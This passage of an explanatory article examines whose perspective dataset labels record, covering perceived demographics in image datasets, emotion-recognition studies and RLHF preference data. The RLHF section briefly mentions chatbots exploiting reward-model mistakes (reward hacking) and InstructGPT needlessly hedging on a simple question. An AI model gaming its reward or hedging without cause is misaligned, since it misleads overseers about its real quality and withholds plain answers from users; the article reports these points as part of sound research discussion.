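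Those services are now old, and their error rates provide little evidence about current models. But their failure on non-binary people had a simpler cause that can also affect newer systems. A classifier whose only gender labels are male and female will mislabel every non-binary person, however well it analyses faces. The classifier that labelled LAION-400M has the same two genders, plus "unclear" and, for boxes with several people, "mixed".

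One reason Girrbach and colleagues give for leaving a non-binary category out of their dataset is that raters rarely use it. They cite FACET, where it makes up fewer than 1% of labels (95 of about 50,000 people). That figure counts the people who looked non-binary to a rater, and nobody knows how many of the 50,000 would describe themselves that way. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that the omission contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets.

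Unlike gender, age can be verified with a birth certificate. Even without one, disagreement between raters sets a lower limit on their errors. PHASE raters chose among five age bands that don't overlap, so at most one band can be right for any person. All three raters agreed on 48.8% of people, so for the other 51.2%, at least one rater must have picked the wrong band or answered "unsure". Disagreement doesn't set an upper limit, because the same feature, such as grey hair, can mislead all three raters.

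FACET's age bands are much wider, with the middle one running from 25 to 65, but the dataset still lists the age of 21% of people as unknown. Gustafson and colleagues say that nobody can tell a person's true age from an image.

To measure the errors directly, a researcher needs pictures of people who have reported their own attributes. Meta's Casual Conversations (about 3,000 people in its first version and 5,600 in its second) and Sony's FHIBE both collected such reports. If raters labelled the same material without seeing the participants' answers, comparing the labels with those answers would give an error rate for each group. These rates would apply to people who agreed to take part in a dataset, who may differ from the people in web photographs.

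Official records are another source of self-descriptions. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) tests face recognition on Brazilian politicians, using the race or colour they declared when they registered. The paper warns that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what a politician declares, so users need to know where these labels came from, too.

### Faces without subjects

Unlike the datasets discussed so far, *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) shows no real people who could, even in principle, have corrected their labels. The researchers used an image generator to make 10,710 pictures of faces for testing software that detects pain, mainly for use with older people who have dementia and cannot report it. Each prompt described a man or a woman aged 20 to 35 or 75 to 93, often with a nationality to suggest a race, such as "Dutch" for White or "Nigerian" for Black.

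Two annotators then judged the faces. Both scored 100% on gender and age, with a kappa of 1.00. On race they scored 93.0% and 90.5%, with a kappa of 0.92. Taati and colleagues take the perfect agreement as a sign that the gender and age labels are "unambiguous and consistently perceivable".

The 100% measures how well the annotators recovered the words of the prompt. The people in these pictures are generated, so they have no real age or gender for the annotators to get right. The annotators and the image generator share conventions about what old women and young men look like, and that was enough for perfect agreement. For race, if an annotator saw a South Asian face where the prompt had asked for a Middle Eastern one, the scoring counts the label as a mistake, but there is no real person whose self-description could show that the prompt was right and the annotator wrong.

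The task was also easy because the two age groups are 40 years apart. PHASE used five adjacent age bands, and its kappa for age was only 0.44.

The dataset still serves its purpose, since testing whether a pain detector works on wrinkled faces requires only faces that look old, and these do. But the raters reached a kappa of 1.00, which is perfect agreement, without any facts about the subjects.

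### Which audits need which label

US official statistics on race have gradually moved from observers' judgments to self-report. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the government's 1977 standard put people of mixed race in whichever category best matched how their community recognised them. The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method, except where observation was more practical. Under the current standard (Office of Management and Budget, 2024), agencies should collect race and ethnicity by self-report wherever possible. Failing that, they may ask someone who knows the person, look up existing records, or have an observer make a best judgment.

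The standard treats these methods differently. Agencies that rely on visual observation don't have to collect detailed categories such as Somali or Haitian. For statistical surveys, agencies must record which method they used and tell the people who use the data. These rules don't bind AI developers, but a dataset that followed them would record the method along with the label. That information tends to be lost when "perceived gender" is shortened to "gender".

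Most public comments OMB received on this point leaned towards prohibiting the collection of race by proxy. Some commenters disagreed, arguing that observation can be just as valuable because it measures a different concept and helps answer different questions, such as how much discrimination results from perceived race.

There is a strong case for using perceived labels to study bias. A landlord who turns away an applicant for looking Arab is acting on appearance, and may not consider how the applicant identifies. Image models similarly learn from pictures and captions, and almost never from what the people pictured would say about themselves. Girrbach and colleagues used labels of perceived race and gender to study bias in this kind of training data. In images whose captions contained crime-related words, people labelled Middle Eastern made up about three times their usual share, and people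 labelled Black about one and a half times theirs. The team also found that how often a word appeared with images of women or of men predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in models trained on such data. Self-reports from 200 million people would be impossible to collect, and would also be the wrong data for these questions.

Labels of perceived traits can still misrepresent how people look to observers. Girrbach and colleagues found examples of Middle Eastern people partly by searching captions for related words. If many of those captions came from news about war or terrorism, the classifier may have learned to associate the category with uniforms and weapons as well as faces, which would exaggerate the category's link to crime. The human check gives some reassurance, but it covered only 648 images.

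It also matters whose perception the labels record. Of PHASE's 84 raters, 73.8% were from the United States and 14.3% reported having one of the three darker skin types. This panel is reasonable for a study of how Americans see people, but it probably wouldn't suit a study of discrimination in Brazil or India.

The right label depends on what an audit is trying to find out:

| Question | Label needed |
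|---|---|
| Does an image model link people who look Middle Eastern with crime? | Perceived race, from raters who resemble the viewers of interest |
| Do generated pictures of doctors show mostly men? | Perceived gender, since the pictures have no subjects |
| Does a camera system miss people with darker skin? | Skin tone in the image, not race |
| Does a service misgender the people who use it? | Gender as the users report it |
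| Does an age check let children through? | Date of birth from a document |
| Do death rates differ between racial groups? | Self-identified race, for both the deaths and the population |

Skin tone has its own row because a detector receives pixels, and people of the same race vary widely in skin colour. Gustafson and colleagues warn against using perceived skin tone as a stand-in for race. In their 2023 tests, a standard person detector located people with the lightest skin more precisely than those with the darkest, a gap that knowing how those people identified would not have helped to explain. Average recall on a fairly strict criterion was 85.0% for the lightest group and 80.4% for the darkest.

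Changing the source of race labels can change health findings. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked medical records to US Census Bureau data. When the researchers replaced the race in the medical records with the race in the Census data, the estimated rate of type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders rose by 3.3 percentage points. A hospital that used its recorded categories to check a diabetes model for fairness would group some patients differently than if it used the Census data.

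Some questions require both a person's own description and an observer's judgment of the same person. To find out whether a hiring tool treats Native American applicants worse when they look Native American, an auditor needs to know both how the applicants identify and how they look to others. A dataset with a single "race" column records at most one of these.

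## How well do observers, and models trained on them, read emotion?

Most people give the same answer about their race year after year, so researchers could compare the race on death certificates with surveys the deceased had answered long before. Feelings, however, can change within minutes. To check whether an observer has read a feeling correctly, researchers have to ask the subject, and the answer can depend on when they ask and how they word the question.

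### Social media posts

Li and colleagues asked 123 people in the United States to submit posts from the previous 12 months and tick every emotion they believed each post expressed, choosing from the 27 emotions in GoEmotions plus "neutral". Six outside raters labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts, with instructions that mirrored the human raters' instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and scored it against the writer's own labels.

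Neither the raters nor the AI models identified emotions well. Average F1 across the 28 categories was 0.32 for the matched raters, 0.28 for the unmatched raters and 0.40 for the AI models. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions, with anger, love and sadness near the top and relief near the bottom. The AI models identified most emotions better than people did, but matched raters did as well or better on grief, sadness and curiosity.

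Some errors were near misses, such as "joy" for "excitement". When Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven, F1 rose to 0.47 for matched raters, 0.45 for unmatched raters and 0.54 for the models. Scores tend to rise anyway when there are fewer categories, and these are still low, so raters often chose an emotion quite unlike the writer's.

The AI models almost never labelled a post neutral. Writers gave that label to 6.3% of their own posts and the human majorities to about 4%, but the AI majority gave it to only 0.1%, or about one post. GoEmotions has the opposite problem, because its raters had to choose "neutral" whenever they weren't certain of any emotion. A developer who replaced those raters with these models would get a very different estimate of how often people are calm, and neither estimate would come from the writers themselves.

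The writers were asked what their post expressed, and some answered up to a year after posting, so their labels aren't quite reports of feeling either. That wording probably raised agreement between writers and raters, since both were judging a text, and agreement with what the writers had felt at the time could be even lower. But forgetful or careless writers would make the raters look less accurate than they were. The researchers judged that the posts could not reasonably justify 9.2% of the writers' labels. They kept these labels, which seems right, because a reader's disbelief doesn't show that the writer was wrong.

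### Raters who resemble the writer

One popular remedy is to recruit raters who share the subject's background. Li and colleagues found that this helps only a little. Individual matched raters had an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for unmatched raters. Their recall was 0.39 versus 0.35, and the difference in precision was not statistically significant.

The difference looks much larger in another of the study's comparisons, where the median post had an F1 of 0.29 when matched raters voted and 0.00 when unmatched raters did. A median of zero means only that on at least half of the posts, the majority vote included none of the writer's emotions. With three raters and 28 boxes, that can easily happen even when one rater has found the right emotion.

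Telling the AI models the writer's age group, gender and race made even less difference. The change in F1 was statistically significant, but the median stayed at about 0.4. The sample was too small to show which of these mattered most, and it included too few non-binary or Hispanic people to study those groups. Matching may well help more across larger cultural gaps, but within the United States it improved F1 by only a few hundredths, against a shortfall of about 0.7. A developer with money for careful recruitment would probably do better to spend it on reaching the writers.

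### Newer models

The five AI models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes how its team won a 25-team contest by using GPT-5 to predict people's ratings of their own feelings. U.S. service-industry workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words, and rated their valence and activation. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025) describes what appears to be the same data project, in which workers did this up to three times a day for two weeks at a time.

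GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the workers' own valence ratings and 0.55 with their activation ratings. A simple model trained on other workers' self-reports had correlations of 0.56 and 0.30. So a modern model can infer a good deal about how people feel from what they write, at least when they have just been asked to write about their feelings, as people posting online usually haven't. GPT-5 also had help from example texts in its prompts, which came with their writers' own ratings. The contest didn't include human raters, so its results don't show whether GPT-5 reads these texts better than a person would.

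Even with those examples, the models showed signs of the same tendency to overestimate emotion. They leaned towards strong ratings in early experiments, so the team told them to choose the weakest rating that the text supported.

The contest also asked teams to forecast how a worker's next rating would differ from the current one. The team's best models for this task used only the worker's identity and previous ratings, not the text. Part of the reason is that someone who reports an unusually good mood will usually report a worse one next time. In the team's experiments, adding the text made the forecasts worse.

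Checking a stronger model only against observers shows little about whether it reads emotion correctly. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to score emotion in therapy sessions and validated the scores against six raters on 450 utterances. Agreement averaged 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the paper counts as good. This supports using the model in place of lay annotators, but it isn't evidence that either the model or the annotators correctly identified how the clients felt.

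### Customers and reviewers

Observers often agree with each other more than they agree with the subjects themselves, and this gap is especially clear in customer service. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers in 12 written chats each. Participants were told they were talking to a bot, but student workers typed the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Participants then labelled their own messages from the first chat. Three outside annotators labelled one chat per participant, 838 messages in total.

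Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and several labels per message. Alpha was 0.61 among the outside annotators but averaged only 0.21 between an outside annotator and the participants.

The outside annotators agreed almost perfectly on gratitude, with a kappa of 0.96. Yet of the messages that either the participant or the annotator labelled as gratitude, both did so for only 28%, and only the annotator did for 56%. This is probably because customers type "thank you" out of politeness. Raters in GoEmotions also agreed most on gratitude, but there it was impossible to tell whether they were right. Here, the participants' own answers suggest that the annotators were mostly recognising a phrase.

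Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as an emotion. For "desire", 91% of the labels came from the annotator alone. The annotators had training and a list of definitions, whereas a participant who asked for a refund probably didn't think of wanting one as an emotion. The annotators do seem to have missed real feelings of fear and relief. In more than 70% of cases, only the participant reported them, and annotators often mistook relief for gratitude.

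The 0.21 figure has other weaknesses as a measure of how well people read emotion. Participants were acting out scenarios, so some may have labelled what their character would feel. They also didn't label the first chat until they had finished all 12, which took about an hour and a half. But two of the three annotators had typed replies in the experiment and the third was the paper's lead author, so they knew the setting far better than an ordinary crowd worker.

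An emotion also involves a judgment about what has happened, such as whether it was fair or whose fault it was. Psychologists call these judgments appraisals. They matter in practice because a company should respond differently to a customer who blames it than to one who blames the weather. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, compared writers' own appraisals with readers' guesses in 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases. Two trained crowd workers rated each review. Their ratings agreed at least moderately with the writers' on pleasantness and fairness, and least on whether the writer held circumstances responsible. They also left questions about who or what was responsible blank more often, which suggests that the reviews often didn't include this information.

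These misreadings carry over to models. Yeo and Jaidka trained models to predict whether writers intended to recommend their purchase, using appraisals and emotions as intermediate steps. Accuracy was 64% with the readers' ratings and 73% with the writers' own. When the models predicted whether writers intended to buy again, accuracy was 63% with the readers' ratings and 69% with the writers'.

Writers' ratings were also easier to predict from the text than readers' ratings. For pleasantness, a model trained and tested on writers' ratings had an F1 of 0.74, while the best model trained and tested on readers' ratings reached 0.58. This reverses the pattern for personality, where words predicted observers' ratings far better than self-ratings, and shows that a subject's own label is not always harder to learn. The difference may have arisen because these writers had answered prompts about their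 emotions, and because an average of only two readers' ratings is noisy.

### Sarcasm

Readers may not recognize when a writer intends sarcasm. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had written, and for an explanation of the sarcastic one. One user's sarcastic tweet thanked an author for being so entertaining at a book signing. The user explained that the author had berated them in front of the audience.

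Three outside raters labelled each tweet. By majority vote, they missed about 30% of the sarcasm that writers had intended, and about 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were sincere. The raters shared a gender and a country, so differences in their backgrounds are unlikely to explain much of these errors.

Sarcasm detectors that had reached an F1 of up to 0.874 on earlier datasets got no higher than 0.364 on these tweets. Oprea and Magdy suspect that the earlier datasets were biased or contained mostly obvious sarcasm. Only 17% of the tweets in their dataset are sarcastic, which could also explain part of the drop, because a high F1 is harder to achieve when sarcasm is rare.

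The missing evidence is sometimes outside the tweet. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) tested whether a writer's earlier tweets help a model detect sarcasm. They helped when the labels came from hashtags such as #sarcasm, which writers add themselves, but not when the labels came from outside annotators. That makes sense if the annotators never saw the earlier tweets. A developer who tested the use of earlier tweets on the annotators' labels would conclude that it didn't work. Hashtags are an imperfect guide to intention, though, because writers also use them to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

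### Speech

A recording contains tone of voice as well as words, so it should give observers more information. El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether models trained on observers' ratings of speech can predict speakers' own ratings. They trained the models on about 150,000 podcast segments that outside listeners had rated for valence and activation. The main test used MuSE, a set of 273 spoken monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their own feelings after each monologue, and outside raters judged the recordings segment by segment.

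The second test used IEMOCAP, a set of conversations between actors. The table gives the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for both datasets. The audio model is WavLM, and the text model is Longformer, which works from transcripts.

| Comparison | MuSE activation | MuSE valence | IEMOCAP activation | IEMOCAP valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers with speakers | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
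| Audio model with observers | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Audio model with speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Text model with observers | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Text model with speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

On MuSE, the audio model predicted observers' activation ratings fairly well, with a CCC of 0.48, even though it had never been trained on that dataset. Its CCC with the speakers' own ratings was 0.03. The first figure is for short segments and the second for whole monologues, but the CCC with speakers was still about zero when the researchers averaged the model's predictions over the segments of each monologue.

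The human observers were no better. Their ratings had no positive agreement with the speakers' reported activation, so a model that imitated them perfectly would also have failed. A plausible reason is that observers judge activation by how energetic a voice sounds, while speakers report how worked up they feel, and a very agitated person can speak quietly.

Valence was easier. The text model's CCC fell from 0.62 against observers' ratings to 0.32 against speakers' own ratings, close to the 0.35 that observers achieved. gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.34 with no training on emotion ratings, the same as the best fine-tuned model.

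El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether training on self-reports would help by further training the models on the actors' self-reports from IEMOCAP. The text model's CCC with MuSE speakers rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.13 for activation and from 0.32 to 0.34 for valence. The audio model's CCC for valence fell from 0.26 to 0.04. This is a weak test of whether the cues are absent from the recordings, because acted conversations are poor training data for natural monologues. A better test would need many natural recordings with self-reports, but El-Tawil and colleagues know of no audio datasets besides IEMOCAP and MuSE that include speakers' own valence and activation ratings.

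The models did much better when speakers were talking about something important to them. The researchers had gpt-oss-20B rate how personally significant each sample's content seemed, from 1 to 5. The same model's predictions of speakers' valence in MuSE had a CCC of 0.8 at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but near zero at levels 1 and 2. The researchers conclude that personal significance is the clearest indicator of when such models can predict self-reports.

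That could be very useful, because a system could abstain when someone isn't talking about anything significant. But the spread of the ratings might also explain the result. If people feel strongly about significant subjects, their valence ratings will range from very good to very bad, and CCC tends to be higher when ratings are spread out. El-Tawil and colleagues checked that significance was almost uncorrelated with valence in MuSE (r = 0.01), but that check wouldn't detect the problem, because the correlation would also be near zero if significant subjects made some speakers miserable and others delighted. The significance scores also came from an AI model, and the researchers reviewed only a tenth of them for obvious errors. Splitting 273 monologues into five levels can also leave few in each.

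### Acted speech and ratings made on rewatching

Results from IEMOCAP alone would greatly understate the problem. The audio model's CCC for activation is 0.61 with observers' ratings and 0.53 with speakers' ratings, and human observers agree well with speakers on both scales. IEMOCAP differs from MuSE in two ways that make it easier for observers to match the speaker.

First, IEMOCAP's speakers were acting, and an actor tries to make an emotion recognisable. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, studied 6,902 acted clips in Italian, each judged by five listeners who chose among seven categories. A single listener was right 66% of the time about which emotion the actor had been asked to perform, and the most common answer among the five was right 79% of the time. The five listeners all agreed on 1,792 clips, and they chose the intended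 emotion on every one.

For acted speech, agreement among listeners is an excellent sign that they have identified the emotion the actor intended. Agreement was a poor sign of what people felt in the customer service chats, where observers agreed almost perfectly on gratitude but the participants gave those judgments little support. Some emotions were hard to convey even in acted speech. Listeners most often confused fear with sadness, and the majority judgment was correct for only 67% of the clips meant to express fear.

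A model trained on the intended emotion also recovered it in 82.5% of test clips, averaged over the seven categories. That is slightly above the listeners' 79%, but the two figures cover different clips, and the researchers selected the best of many models by its test score. Giordano and colleagues caution that the instruction given to an actor is still less a record of what the actor privately felt.

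The other difference is when the speakers rated themselves. In MuSE, they did it right after speaking, based on what they felt. In IEMOCAP, they watched their recordings first, so their self-reports were partly observations of their own face and voice, the same evidence an outside observer has. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably why IEMOCAP's self-reports agree better with observers. Comparing the two datasets can't show how much of the higher agreement comes from acting and how much from rewatching. The ratings also cover different lengths of speech, about four seconds in IEMOCAP and two minutes in MuSE.

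The timing of a self-report therefore has to suit the system's purpose. A system meant to detect a caller's growing distress needs ratings made in the moment. Ratings people make while rewatching a recording may be fine for a system that gives them feedback on how they come across. If developers label both kinds "self-report" and combine them, the training target will fall somewhere between the two, and test scores will depend on the proportions of each.

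Momentary ratings interrupt people, so they have to be short. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, collected mood ratings with emoji, which the paper calls direct but coarse, and also measured the sentiment of what participants wrote. Sentiment improved more with the mindfulness chatbot than with a general one, but the difference in self-reported mood was not statistically significant. A company that tracked only the sentiment of users' messages would have reported a success that the mood ratings didn't confirm. A pilot study with a coarse scale could have missed a real difference in mood. It's equally possible that the chatbot taught people to write more positively without making them feel much better.

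### Faces

Much of the software meant to read emotions from faces relies on the idea that each basic emotion has its own facial signal, such as a scowl for anger. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that tested this for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The average effect size for an emotion and its predicted expression occurring together was 0.13 counting only full expressions, and 0.23 including partial ones. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their face showed it averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that these emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

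A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the link is up to 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and that only about a quarter of earlier pooled results in social and personality psychology were as large.

The reply makes a convincing case that faces and feelings are related, but a moderate average effect is far from enough to infer one person's feelings from one face. A correlation of 0.30 means that facial expression accounts for 9% of the variation in reported intensity. If both followed a bell curve, a person whose expression was stronger than average would have about a 60% chance of also feeling the emotion more strongly than average, compared with 50% by chance.

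A person's face can mislead observers on a video call. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, researchers induced anger, joy or sadness in the person speaking. Speakers reported feeling the intended emotion most strongly in each condition, but their facial expressions of anger and sadness didn't differ significantly between conditions. Expressions of joy differed only because sad speakers showed less of it. Angry speakers didn't show significantly less joy than joyful ones, perhaps because people smile out of politeness on calls.

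Older software for recognising facial expressions had similar trouble with anything other than happiness. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* compares its output with the self-reports of students using a computer tutor. Overall agreement was 75.6% after the researchers grouped similar emotions, but it was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise. The overall figure mostly reflects the emotions that students reported often, and it isn't corrected for chance. Agreement was also more than 10% higher when students gave an emotion the top rating than when they gave it a middling one. Strong feelings seem easier to read from faces, as they may be from speech.

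These studies mostly look for a few standard expressions, and a model that learns from subtler movements might do better. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) offer the best evidence for this in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, along with the viewers' reports of what they felt. They then used 102 measures of the facial expressions in each recording, taken from human raters and a neural network, to predict those reports.

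One viewer's face predicted the average feelings that a video evoked with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging many viewers' faces raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80. Facial expressions contain information about at least 12 kinds of emotional experience, but individuals react so differently that it becomes clear only when many people's expressions are averaged. A film studio could use this method to learn which scenes frighten audiences, but an employer who pointed a camera at one worker would have only the weak signal from a single recording.

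Even the figures for single recordings don't show how well a person's face reveals what they feel. In the main analysis, Cowen and colleagues compared the prediction from one viewer's face with reports from other viewers of the same video. The viewer's own report might have matched better. Other features of the study make faces look easier to read than they usually are. The researchers told viewers to use their faces expressively, after some people in a pilot said they had been suppressing their reactions. They also adjusted the correlations upwards to correct for noise. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, a company that has sold tools for measuring emotional expression.

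A model fitted to American faces did worse on Japanese ones, largely because people in Japan showed many of the same emotions with smaller movements. Predictions improved greatly once the researchers adjusted for each country's usual intensity of expression. A rater or model used to American faces could therefore mistake a normal Japanese expression of joy for indifference. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

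### What the EU AI Act restricts

The European Union has restricted emotion recognition partly because of doubts about whether it works. The preamble to the EU's AI Act (2024) cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, and notes that the expression of emotion varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes.

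Outside those settings, emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. High-risk systems are subject to requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, which had not yet begun to apply in December 2026. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, except in some law enforcement cases.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Detecting a smile doesn't count unless the system infers from it that the person is happy, and the preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The ban prohibits a call centre from analysing its employees' voices to detect anger, but not its customers' voices.

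Written words are not biometric data, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also limit the workplace ban on inferring emotions to biometric data. An employer in the EU may not infer workers' morale from their faces on video calls, but the ban does not cover running a sentiment model on their messages. Other laws, such as data protection law, may still prohibit it.

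## Whose preferences does reinforcement learning from human feedback record?

Chatbot developers also train on guesses about people, which is easy to miss because the labels are attached to responses. A worker reads a prompt and marks one of two responses as better, which usually means better for the person who typed the prompt. What that person wanted is a first-person fact. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such judgments to shape a chatbot's behaviour.

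The classic case is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI built it and are unusually open about whose preferences it learned.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text and often failed to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

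In the second step the contractors compared answers. The model produced between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts a difference in score into the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

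P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]).

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that a reward model learns if it fits the comparisons well:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln[P ÷ (1 − P)].

Developers train the reward model with the same logarithmic penalty they use for yes-or-no labels, which fits its scores to the raters' choices as closely as possible.

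The third step needs no human labels. The chatbot answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a chatbot that chases the score without restraint learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In its basic form, the quantity to maximise is the average of

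r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives response y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that many later projects, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2, use a simpler method called direct preference optimisation. It trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Whoever made the comparisons still determines what the chatbot learns.

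### The contractors and the customers

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out its models. OpenAI asked the contractors to try to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Each comparison is therefore an observer's label of what someone else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, because their labelers were not the users, what a user intended could differ from what a labeler inferred from the prompt.

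The contractors also couldn't see how customers would use an answer. A customer might be a programmer testing a prompt for an app whose own users wanted something else. Early in the project, OpenAI had contractors judge whether a response was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the response. The contractors continued to guess how long an answer the customer wanted, which can take just as much speculation.

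The paper's agreement rates compare contractors with each other, not with customers. The contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ignoring ties, chance agreement would be 50%, so these rates correspond to a kappa of about 0.45 and 0.55. Ouyang and colleagues consider the rates quite high for such a complex task, and researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

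The main test of the finished model had the same limitation. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The second group of contractors favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't merely learned the first group's quirks. Customers would probably have agreed with such a strong preference, since GPT-3 often didn't even attempt the task. A stranger is more likely to misjudge what a customer wants on finer matters such as length and tone.

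InstructGPT may have learned to hedge partly from the labelling instructions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so it could have picked up the habit without any customer asking for it.

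### Brief or detailed?

Suppose that, of the many users who ask a chatbot how to descale a kettle, 70% want a couple of sentences and 30% want a full guide. Raters see only the question, and when they compare a brief answer with a detailed one, they choose the detailed one 65% of the time. The reward model learns to score the detailed answer higher by ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.62, which pushes the chatbot toward detail. If the users had made the comparisons themselves, the reward model would have scored the detailed answer lower by ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30), or about 0.85, and pushed the chatbot toward brevity instead.

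The third step then magnifies the difference. The chatbot that maximises the quantity above multiplies its original odds of giving the detailed answer by e^(gap ÷ β). If it starts out giving each kind of answer half the time and β is 0.2, the results are as follows:

| | Raters make the comparisons | Users make the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the detailed answer | 65% | 30% |
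| Reward gap in favour of detail | +0.62 | −0.85 |
| Detailed answers after training | 96% | 1% |
| Users who get the kind of answer they want | 32% | 69% |

Before this step, half of the users got the kind of answer they wanted. Training on the raters' choices lowers that to 32%, even though the raters had only a modest preference for detail. Training on the users' choices raises it to 69%. No labels could raise it above 70%, because the question reads the same whoever types it and doesn't show which kind of answer they want. To serve the other 30% as well, the chatbot would have to ask people what they want or remember it from earlier conversations.

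As with emotion labels, measuring agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem. Here, two randomly chosen raters agree 54.5% of the time, and a rater agrees with a user 44% of the time. If the raters chose detail more often, in 90% of comparisons, they would agree with each other 82% of the time and with users only 34%.

Raters might favour detail because longer answers look more helpful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity among the common sources of error in preference data for this reason, and recommends evaluations that control for length. Controlling for length removes a bias developers already know about, but it doesn't show what users want. A correction that exactly cancelled the raters' lean towards detail would reduce the gap to zero, whereas the users' own gap is −0.85.

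In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions change what raters reward, and that raters who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. This would be another source of shared error, but the hypothesis remains untested. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing reply and a blunt one equally often, strained raters choose the soothing one 70% of the time, and half of the labels come from strained raters. The soothing reply would win 60% of comparisons and receive a reward 0.41 higher than the blunt one, and buying more labels would not remove the gap.

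Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer predictions and an audit plan, but no measurements. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among these workers comes from safety labelling and content moderation rather than from ranking chatbot answers. The idea is worth checking, especially where the same people do both jobs, but it isn't yet a reason to distrust any particular dataset.

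### Who judges whose prompt

InstructGPT's contractors judged prompts written by strangers, which was unusual at the time. Chalkidis surveyed the public documents on six model families from five companies and found that in most early projects, the workers who judged the responses had also written the prompts. In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers chatted with a model about any topic and chose between two possible replies at each turn to continue the conversation. Meta had workers write a prompt for Llama 2 and then choose between two responses. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety.

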